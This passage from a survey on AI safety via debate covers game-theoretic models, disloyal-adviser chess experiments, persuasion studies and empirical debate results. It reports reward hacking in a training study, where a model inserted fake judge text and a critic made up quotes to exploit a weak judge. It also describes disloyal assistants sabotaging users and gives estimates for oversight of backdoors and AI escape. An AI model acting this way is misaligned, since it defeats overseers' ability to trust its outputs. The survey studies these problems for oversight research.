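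If both assistants find everything, each side should choose at random, because an honest debater who always prepared for the first lie would soon face only the second. With random choices, the honest debater has the right rebuttal half the time and wins 65% of debates. The table shows the honest debater's chance of winning with other assistants when both sides play as well as they can.

| The liar's assistant finds | Honest assistant finds both rebuttals | Honest assistant finds only the first rebuttal |
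|---|---|---|
| Both lies | 65% | 40% |
| Only the first lie | 90% | 90% |
| Only the second lie | 90% | 40% |

The honest side does 25 percentage points worse when its own assistant is weaker and 25 points better when the liar's assistant is weaker. The result also depends on which statements an assistant misses. In the bottom right cell, the two assistants are equally limited, but the honest side still does badly because the liar has found the one lie that the honest side's assistant can't answer.

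The same game shows why a plain oracle can fail. Suppose the honest debater always prepares for whichever lie has been more common so far, and the liar knows this and uses the other one. The honest debater then wins only 40% of debates, although using either rebuttal every time would have won about 65%. The average regret stays at 0.25 however long they play. The debater can fix this by tossing a coin when there are only two rebuttals, but the assistant has to supply the randomness when there are 2⁵⁰⁰ statements to choose from.

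A debater may not notice that their assistant is poor. If the liar always uses the second lie and the honest debater's assistant can find only the first rebuttal, the honest debater's true regret is 0.5, because the missing rebuttal would have won 90% of debates instead of 40%. But the assistant compares past results only with those of statements it can find, so it would estimate the regret as zero.

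An honest debater who replies after hearing the lie doesn't have to guess what it will be, and wins 90% of debates if their assistant finds every rebuttal. But replying second doesn't protect against gaps in what the assistant can rebut. Suppose there are 1,000 lies and the honest debater's assistant can rebut 999 of them. The honest debater wins 89.95% of debates against a liar who picks a lie at random, but 40% against a liar whose assistant can find the one gap. The liar's assistant therefore doesn't have to be much better overall, as long as it is better at finding lies the honest debater's assistant can't rebut.

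### The judge sets the payoffs

All these percentages come from the judge's verdicts. The definitions of regret and best response don't include truth, so an assistant that plays perfectly finds whatever persuades the judge.

Suppose a more gullible judge sides with the honest debater only 45% of the time after the right rebuttal and 20% of the time after the wrong one. The algorithms work as well as before and lead to the same random choices, but the honest debater now wins 32.5% of debates. If the debaters could choose which answer to defend, both would choose the false one. Better assistants bring the debaters closer to the equilibrium, which is good only if the judge favours the truth there. Only experiments can show how often real judges do.

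### When the assistant isn't loyal

By definition, an oracle returns the best statement for its user, but a real assistant might be trying to make its user lose. A user who can't search the alternative statements has little chance of noticing.

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, describe the same problem for a chess player whose much stronger adviser may be loyal or may want the player to lose. The player knows only the probability of each. In the simplest case, a prize is behind one of *N* doors and the adviser knows which. A player with no other information about the doors should follow the advice whenever the chance that the adviser is loyal is above 1/*N*. With 100 doors, the player should follow the advice even if the adviser is 98% likely to be lying.

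Debaters can usually argue without their assistant. Suppose a debater wins 40% of debates unaided, 90% with a loyal assistant and 10% with a disloyal one. If the assistant is loyal with probability *p*, following it improves the debater's chances when 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) > 0.4, or *p* > 37.5%. For a weaker debater who wins only 15% unaided, the threshold drops to about 6%. Weaker debaters therefore have more reason to follow an assistant they distrust, even though they are less able to check it.

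Miller and colleagues expect a smart disloyal adviser to suggest strong moves at first and then one that looks good but fails several moves later. The best move sometimes looks strange to people, and a disloyal adviser can say anything a loyal one can, so a loyal adviser may have to recommend a weaker move that the player will accept.

The paper proposes training four AIs: a player, an opponent and two kinds of adviser, loyal and disloyal. The main measurement would be how likely an adviser has to be loyal before the player stops ignoring it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. The paper also suggests having a loyal and a disloyal adviser debate chess moves in front of the player, which would be a version of AI safety via debate. It reports no results.

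### Budgets that include the assistant

When a theorem limits a debater's computing power, the limit can cover the person and the assistant together. The earlier guarantees then become conditions on assistants:

- In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side's assistant has to be able to write or check the whole transcript. The liar's assistant can be as strong as it likes.
- In prover-estimator debate, Bob's assistant has to be able to call on Alice's. The guarantee fails if hers is stronger and he has no access to it.
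- In the sampling protocol, Bob needs little more than a random number generator, but an honest Alice needs an assistant that answers every subclaim correctly.

The debate also requires each assistant to be loyal to its debater. If Alice's assistant is disloyal, she can lose while defending a true claim, so completeness fails; if Bob's is disloyal, a false claim can pass, so soundness fails. In the contract review, Bob's assistant could read all 60,000 answers, find the bad clause and point Bob to a harmless one instead. He couldn't tell without reading the answers himself.

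The sampling protocol has an advantage here when Bob can be an ordinary program, because people can read the program to check that it does what it should. Nobody can check a large language model this way, and Alice still has to rely on one.

Giving both debaters the same model makes their assistants equally strong, but it doesn't ensure that each assistant will help its user. If the model is disposed to make the false answer win, it can help the debater defending that answer and sabotage the other.

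### Chess players with computers

People have competed through stronger assistants in chess for decades. In June 1998, Garry Kasparov, the top-rated player in the world, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each with a computer running chess software beside him. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess shortly before. With computers, they drew 3–3. This was only one short match, but the result is consistent with equal assistants evening out differences between their users, since a computer that catches every tactical mistake gives more help to the player who is worse at calculating.

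A 2005 online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers, against a field that included grandmasters with strong chess programs. They seem to have been better at deciding which positions to explore and which program to believe. A debater with several assistants might gain from the same skill.

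Chess programs have improved so much since then that a person may have little to add. Miller and colleagues note that by 2017 Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, was far better than the best humans, and that it then lost a 100-game match to DeepMind's AlphaZero without winning a game.

Unlike debaters, these players could also rely on their programs not to work against them and on the rules of chess to determine the winner. Checkmate ends the game regardless of who suggested the move or how well it was explained. In a debate, the judge decides who wins, so an assistant can win by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

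Even in chess, an assistant gains from understanding people. Miller and colleagues point out that a perfect program would rate all drawn positions as equal, although human opponents find some much harder to defend than others. To win more games, the program would have to learn where people make mistakes. A debate assistant has more to gain from this knowledge because it can apply it to the judge as well as the opponent.

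### One honest adviser and two liars

*Deception Chess* describes a game in which Alex, a fairly weak human player, faced a chess program and took advice from three stronger players in an online chat. Two of the advisers wanted Alex to lose. The honest adviser was Zane, who also organised the game and wrote it up. The advisers were very roughly 700 rating points better than Alex, a gap at which the stronger player would normally score about 98%.

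Alex, who won, had focused on whether each suggested move was good rather than on who was lying, and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. Alex found it much easier to compare the suggestions than to find good moves alone. That is encouraging for debate, which relies on a judge being able to assess arguments they couldn't have produced.

But Alex also put 70% on one of the liars, Aphyer, being the honest adviser. Two moments in the game show how this happened:

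- At move 21, Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer thought it was the best move and made up a worry that the queen could get trapped. Alex believed Aphyer and played something safer. Computer analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a possible blunder.
- At move 30, Zane recommended giving up some material for a simple winning endgame. The others found this suspicious and Alex didn't play it. Zane later wondered whether an honest adviser should avoid suggesting good moves that look like tricks.

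Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest at first and betray Alex later. The program played so badly that the chance never came, though Aphyer thinks another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough. Alex's win is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it depended partly on an opponent that gave away pawns and on Aphyer waiting too long to betray Alex.

The second game went worse. The player was new to chess, and the advisers were much stronger than those in the first game. The honest adviser could rarely explain more than a move or two ahead and had to fall back on general principles, which the liars could also quote. Short of time, the player followed a liar's suggestion to take a rook, which the honest adviser had called a horrible blunder, and lost the queen.

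Zane never organised a third game. The first two had different players and advisers, and a time limit affected the second, so they can't show how the skill gap changes the result, though the direction is worrying. A reader suggested repeating the experiment with language models in every role and chess programs of different strengths behind them, which would allow hundreds of games.

### AI against debate champions

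Even the best human debaters may be at a large disadvantage if their opponent has an AI assistant and they don't. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a debater or an AI system, and then rated it again. The debaters picked the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

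The team then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of practice to help them catch up. They debated the AI that had beaten them, reviewed how much each of their old conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly and AI still led by 4.1 points. The debaters had no AI assistant during the conversations themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person and an AI would do together.

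The gap between the AI and the coached debaters disappeared when the AI was limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them.

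Those claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a speaker's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's feeling that the speaker had lied or made things up.

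A debate might correct this, because an opponent has a strong incentive to point out false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test that. Their setup is closer to consultancy, with one speaker and no opponent, and the policy proposals had no correct answer. But an unaided human opponent would struggle to rebut every claim in time. Answering 37 claims with 30 words each would take over half an hour at the debaters' writing speed, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

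Strict limits on the length and timing of each turn are easy to enforce and would make debates between unequal sides fairer, because the side with the stronger assistant could not gain an advantage by producing more text. That side would still be better at searching for arguments, and if its assistant found the one lie that has no rebuttal, it could state it in a single sentence.

When the team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This is reassuring for elections but less so for debate, where the judge gives a verdict straight away.

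Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that equal access to the best AI doesn't make a contest fair, because the supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. In the two-lies game, the honest side's chances fall from 65% to 40% if the assistant both debaters use refuses to write one of the rebuttals.

### Checking an assistant that nobody can inspect

A debater who can't trust an assistant may still be able to check what it writes. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which a person can accept a claim from a model with unlimited computing power, without seeing how the model works or trusting its explanation. The person runs a series of checks, and two numbers have to be known for each:

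- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly, however the model answers.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

A false claim then passes a check with probability at most *q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), even if every botched check counts as a pass. The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q̄* after each passed check. They reject the claim if any check fails and accept it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim.

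The proof treats the score like a gambler's money. If the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it never rises. A gambler who starts with 1 and never has favourable odds has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. So with δ at 5%, a false claim has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked.

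The number of checks needed depends on how reliable they are. Suppose an assistant claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices) *A* and *B* gives *C*. Freivalds' test picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less work than multiplying *A* and *B*. A wrong *C* passes the test at most half the time, so *q* is 1/2. If the person carries out 98% of tests correctly, *q̄* is 0.51 and five passes are enough. A correct *C* passes all five tests with probability at least 90%, provided the assistant always answers properly.

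Suppose the claim is that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If one requirement is violated, a random check finds the violation only one time in 100. With the same 98% reliability, accepting the schedule takes 305 passed checks, about three times as much work as checking the whole list once. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule also falls to 0.2%. Both problems would be far worse for an obfuscated argument with a million steps.

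People naturally want to follow up on whatever looks suspicious, and a clever model might steer them towards harmless details. Zhang and colleagues therefore mix the person's own questions with random checks at a rate fixed in advance, and assume that the person's questions catch nothing. If half the checks in the matrix example are random tests, the number of passes rises from 5 to 11 and a correct *C* survives with a probability of at least 80%. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence.

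These guarantees hold only where someone can supply *q* and *c*. For a matrix or a schedule, *q* follows from the structure of the task. For an argument about whether a statistical method is sound, it's hard to see how anyone would determine *q*. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult exam questions, but they used a second language model in place of the person, so the simulations don't measure how reliably people carry out such checks.

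A debater also needs more than true statements from an assistant. In the two-lies game, a disloyal assistant that knows which lie the opponent will tell can supply the rebuttal to the other lie. That rebuttal is correct and passes every check, but the honest debater wins only 40% of the time. To notice the sabotage, the debater would have to know that a better reply existed, but the debater was using the assistant to find that reply. A second assistant could suggest it, unless it had the same reason to withhold it.

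## Experiments with weaker judges and unequal debaters

Most experiments on debate measure how often a judge picks the right answer after reading an argument between two people or AI models. The judge has to be at some disadvantage, so experimenters either hide a text that the debaters can read or show everyone the same material and use a less able judge. Debate has done well with hidden texts, but results are mixed when the judge is less able. Very few experiments have made one debater stronger than the other.

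### Stories that only the debaters had read

The first clear success used people in every role. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories from the hard part of QuALITY. The debaters could read the whole story, which averaged about 28,000 characters. The judge saw the question, two possible answers and the short quotes the debaters chose to reveal. Software marked each quote as genuine, so nobody could invent one. Judges decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered their score.

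The team compared debate with consultancy, which has since become the usual baseline. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, and gets twice as much space as one debater so that the judge reads the same amount per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones and training produces a model that argues equally well for both.

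Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quote, while in 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge. More skilled speakers should therefore make debate better and consultancy worse. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, the two methods did equally well, perhaps because the model wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

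Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested that prediction on the same kind of question. They made AI speakers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The most persuasive speakers, based on GPT-4 Turbo, produced these results:

| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
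|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

As the speakers became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Persuasiveness helps a consultant most when the consultant is defending the wrong answer, because there is no opponent to object.

These are large effects, but the main AI judge was also GPT-4 Turbo, so it was as capable as the debaters and its only disadvantage was not being able to read the story. When an AI judge could read the story, it was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% when it relied on the debate.

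It is also unclear how much the arguing helped. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that Khan and colleagues' judges did better with the verified quotes alone than with the quotes and arguments together. Extra rounds of debate didn't help either. Much of the gain may therefore have come from debaters competing to find the right passages. That is useful when a judge has no time to read, but people who supervise a more capable AI system usually won't have software that verifies its facts.

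### How much the truth is worth against a stronger liar

In most of these debates, copies of the same model argued both sides. Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths, built from four models, and gave them Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the first player's expected chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

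Each debater got one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. A 100-point lead in rating means winning 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead means winning 91%. The rating for correct answers was higher, and the gap grew with the debater's overall skill.

If defending the truth is worth 100 points, the formula gives an honest debater a 64% chance of beating an equally strong liar. The chances are even if the liar is 100 points stronger, and the honest debater's chance falls to 24% if the liar is 300 points stronger. The ratings are based on the assumption that skill adds up in this simple way, so they can't capture effects such as a single lie that only a strong debater can refute. But they suggest that a large enough difference in skill would cancel the advantage of being right.

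Most of the evidence that this advantage grows with skill comes from debates about stories the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues repeated the rating exercise with five debaters on a wider range of tasks, and all five did better when defending the correct answer. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, the advantage did not clearly grow with skill, and stronger debaters made little difference to the judge's accuracy.

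### Success at a 400-point gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* also uses Elo ratings, but to compare the judge with the debaters. The ratings measure each model's general ability and come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. Each of 13 models judged debates between copies of each of the others, on 20 questions from each of four tests. As already seen on TruthfulQA, stronger models judged better but debated no better on two of the other tests. On BoolQ, neither judging nor debating ability changed much with model strength.

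The paper then asks whether a weak trusted model could oversee a much stronger one by working upwards in steps. The weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so even three steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success at a gap of 400 points is:

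- 51.7% for debate,
- 13.5% for Mafia, a game where players look for a liar in the group,
- 10.0% for finding a hidden backdoor in code,
- 9.4% for a simulated AI escape.

The estimate for debate is far higher than those for the other games, but it is less than two percentage points better than guessing, since a judge who picks between two answers at random is right half the time. A random player of the other games almost always loses. The debate estimate is also an extrapolation, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The rise in judging ability over the range tested is a more solid result.

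### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest early test of real differences in ability. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate 128 questions from each of nine tasks and tested four judges of different strengths. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters.

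Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but a more demanding comparison is with the judge answering alone. On the text tasks without a hidden source, this depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after reading a debate than on its own.
- GPT-3.5 improved slightly.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters, did worse.

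A very weak judge may be unable to use the arguments, while a judge as strong as the debaters has little to learn from them and may still pick up a mistake from them. The team also read 12 debates about logic puzzles that the strongest judge had got wrong. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw.

Two years later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and gave a more specific account of when debate helps. It tested them on programming contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the solution. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

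Elasky and colleagues scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves every solution can't score above 50%.

| Task | Debaters (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4, not significant |
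| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

Pairs benefited when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. The size of the gap in solve rates doesn't predict which pairs benefit. The first two pairs have almost the same gap, but only the first gained much.

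The judges in those two pairs also checked less of the work themselves. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the solution itself in 82% of the reviewed cases. That fell to 31% when it read a full debate, because it tended to summarise what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to separate this explanation from others, but developers can measure both conditions before relying on debate.

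The critic helps a stronger judge less. When the team replaced the judge in the first pair with the same model as the debaters, the judge's score without a critic rose from 69% to 81%, while its score with one stayed at about 83%. The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14 points to 3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also reduced the gain, to 7 points, so part of the original gain came from instructions that had lowered the judge's score without a critic.

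A single opening critique was about as useful as a full debate with rebuttals. Where debate helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the judge was in effect adopting the critic's better verdict. That is a useful way to improve rewards, but it doesn't show that a judge can resist a critic who lies, because nobody in these debates had to defend a position they had judged false.

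### Two advisers of different ability

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used debaters that differed in ability. They gave expert-level science and general knowledge questions to two models and kept 620 cases where the models disagreed. The main analysis uses questions that exactly one of the two got right. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 was right on about 64% of these questions and GPT-4o on 36%. The other pair, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, had a similar gap. The judges were two small models that could correctly answer only about 20% of the questions alone. None of the models had a hidden text.

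In the debate condition, each model had to keep defending its first answer for five turns. The team's alternative, called disagreement resolution, told both models to look for the truth together. Each turn they identified the point on which their disagreement depended, and either model could adopt the other's answer. The average results were:

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
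| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who argue separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate's large apparent improvement over the judge alone comes mostly from narrowing the choice to two answers, one of which is correct. A judge who picked between them at random would be right half the time. The arguments added nothing on average, and the judges did better when the same two models made their cases without answering each other.

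This is weak evidence on whether a stronger liar beats a weaker honest debater, because the averages mix debates in which the stronger model was right with debates in which it was wrong. But a judge who always sided with the stronger model would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than the judges were with any of the methods. The judges didn't know which model was stronger, and the debates didn't reliably reveal it.

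Disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, it beat debate by 6.3 points when the judge was the weakest for that set of questions. With the two stronger levels of judge, debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn from a conflict that would only confuse a weak one.

The cooperative method works so well for weak judges because it leaves them almost nothing to decide. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the shared answer 605 times out of 607, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the models had agreed on the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are reasonably honest, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if they aren't. That is hard to accept, because two models trying to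 mislead the judge in disagreement resolution would only have to agree, while in a debate at least one of them has an incentive to object.

### What judges believed before the debate

A judge who scores 90% after a debate may have known the answers already. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* controls for this by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate. The experiment covered ten specific claims on each of ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. The researchers recruited 507 people and balanced the groups so that about half started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' only disadvantage was having less expertise, since no text was hidden from them.

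In the main debate condition, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), while in consultancy it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate seems to have corrected many people who started out wrong, even though the final accuracy was only slightly better than guessing.

The size of the effect is uncertain, though. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. The debate group also started 10 percentage points below the consultancy group, so some of its improvement could be a return to chance level. Combining several people's answers worked better, with group accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers weighted votes by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

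AI judges started from a very different position. Without any special instructions, the larger models already knew most of the answers:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant, but the other two changes are not. Gemma's result is the worrying one because a small model that was usually right did no better than chance after reading a debate in which one side told the truth.

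To make the AI judges more like the human ones, the researchers also instructed half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with that instruction were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. But this part of the experiment tests obedience as much as judgement, because a model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may be following instructions, unlike a person with a false belief, who wants to know the truth.

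The title's contrast between people and AI models also doesn't always hold. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories, debate raised the accuracy of both human and AI judges by 28 percentage points. People were more accurate after debate only because they were more accurate to begin with. Still, the newer study gives developers a reason not to assume that an AI judge will respond to arguments as people do. This matters because most debate experiments use AI judges to save money.

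Panels of AI judges had a problem similar to the shared errors in the sampling protocol. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Discussion improved the accuracy of seven judges drawn from different models, with different personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

### Debaters trained to win

All the AI debaters so far were general-purpose models instructed to debate. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that such models have been trained to be honest, which may make them poor liars. The debate proposal, however, concerns models that practise against a judge for a long time and learn what works.

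*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early attempt that again used hidden stories, trained a model on the judge's verdicts in debates against itself. The starting model won 31% of debates against other versions of itself, and the fully trained model won 67%. Judges also became more accurate. Models trained as consultants mostly learned to repeat themselves, reusing the same quotes in their second speech.

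A Google DeepMind team trained debaters on a task without hidden information. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit its judge's errors instead of getting better at the task. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. A model called Alice solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller, fixed model judged its answers. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. Alice started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, though only by a modest margin. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

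When Alice worked alone, she learned to cheat by inserting text written as if it came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such text. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%.

In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique and earned whatever share of the reward Alice didn't. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers would have reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the higher peak because, for tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

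The team then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge much easier to exploit, but adding a third turn, in which Alice answered Bob's critique, reversed most of the effect. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals add little for judges who can check a critique themselves.

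With the weakened judge, Bob made up quotes from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Even with the normal judge, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques in early trials and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this, though it also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Although both players were the same model with the same computing power, Bob had dominated because of a weakness in the judge.

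Kenton and colleagues now think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, in which Alice's accuracy also rose but Bob exploited the judge with spurious critiques. So debate training can make answers more accurate even when the debates are partly dishonest.

In a separate test, the team rewarded Bob for moving the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not Alice's answer was right. Bob could learn to tell whether her answer was right, but he improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

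### Why the results conflict

The table shows how much these studies vary in design. "Assigned" means that the experimenters chose a wrong answer for one side to defend.

| Study | Judge's disadvantage | Debaters' positions | Compared with | Effect of debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | hidden story | assigned | consultancy | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | hidden story | assigned | consultancy | +22 |
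| Kenton and colleagues (2024), no hidden text | ability | assigned | judge alone | mixed, small at best |
| Elasky and colleagues | ability | chosen freely | proposer without a critic | 0 to +16 |
| Jiang and colleagues | ability | own first answer | two separate consultants | −8 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges | expertise | assigned | own earlier answer | +16 |

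Whether debate appears to help can depend on the baseline, even within one experiment. In Jiang and colleagues' data, debate is 30 points better than the judge alone but 8 points worse than two separate consultants.

Consultancy is an especially easy baseline to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, because a judge who always believes the consultant then scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested consultants who argued for the answer they thought was right. On the text tasks without a hidden source, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge could score 84% by always agreeing. On tasks with hidden texts, this version of consultancy was more accurate than the equivalent version of debate.

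But a judge who always agrees with the model never catches the 16% of answers that are wrong, and training would then reward them. Judges noticed wrong answers much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they did somewhat worse in debate when the model had chosen correctly. The better method therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm a rewarded mistake does. For a developer worried about a model that misleads its supervisors on purpose, the wrong answers matter most, so overall accuracy is a poor guide.

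The task determines how the arguments can help the judge. A quote from a hidden story gives any judge new information, but a flaw in a program or proof is useful only to a judge who can check it. The judge's existing knowledge also limits the gain, since a judge who starts at 93% can't improve by 28 points.

Prompting and training also test different things. Experiments with prompted models, such as the GPT-3.5 test of randomised debaters, measure whether arguments help the judge today. Training experiments show whether the judge's verdicts remain useful once the debaters have learned to exploit them. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a rebuttal may add nothing to a single debate but still discourage lies during training, because a critic gains less from making up an error when the other side can answer.

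### Free-form argument and protocols with proofs

None of these studies tests a debate protocol with proven guarantees. Their debaters write free-form arguments, and the judge decides who is right overall. The debaters don't have to split a claim into subclaims, commit to a complete transcript, or show that an argument would survive a few errors. Elasky and colleagues say that the problem of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their setup.

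The difference affects how hard the judge's job is. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob points to one step and the judge checks only that step. In the 2026 training experiment, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Her answer may be right even if Bob finds a real mistake in her reasoning, so the judge may have to solve the whole problem. Kenton and colleagues recognise that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. Results from free-form debate, good or bad, therefore neither confirm the theorems nor count against them.

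Only a few small experiments come closer to the formal protocols: the 2018 pixel game, the OpenAI physics debates, and the tests by Guan and Hou and by Guan and colleagues. The most important case for unequal computing power, in which a weaker model defends the correct answer against a stronger model defending the wrong one, has not been tested directly. A direct test would widen the gap between the two models until the judge starts choosing the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues' tournament included some mismatched pairs, but they debated stories hidden from the judge and used free-form arguments. Running the direct test with a formal protocol would show whether the honest side can win with less computing power, as the theory of doubly-efficient debate predicts when the weaker model can still work through every step.

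## A safety case that relies on debate training

A company that trains a model by debate has to decide whether that model is honest enough for its job. The theorems don't settle this, because they describe debaters who play as well as possible, and training may not produce such debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else has to be true for a proof about best play to support a claim about a real model.

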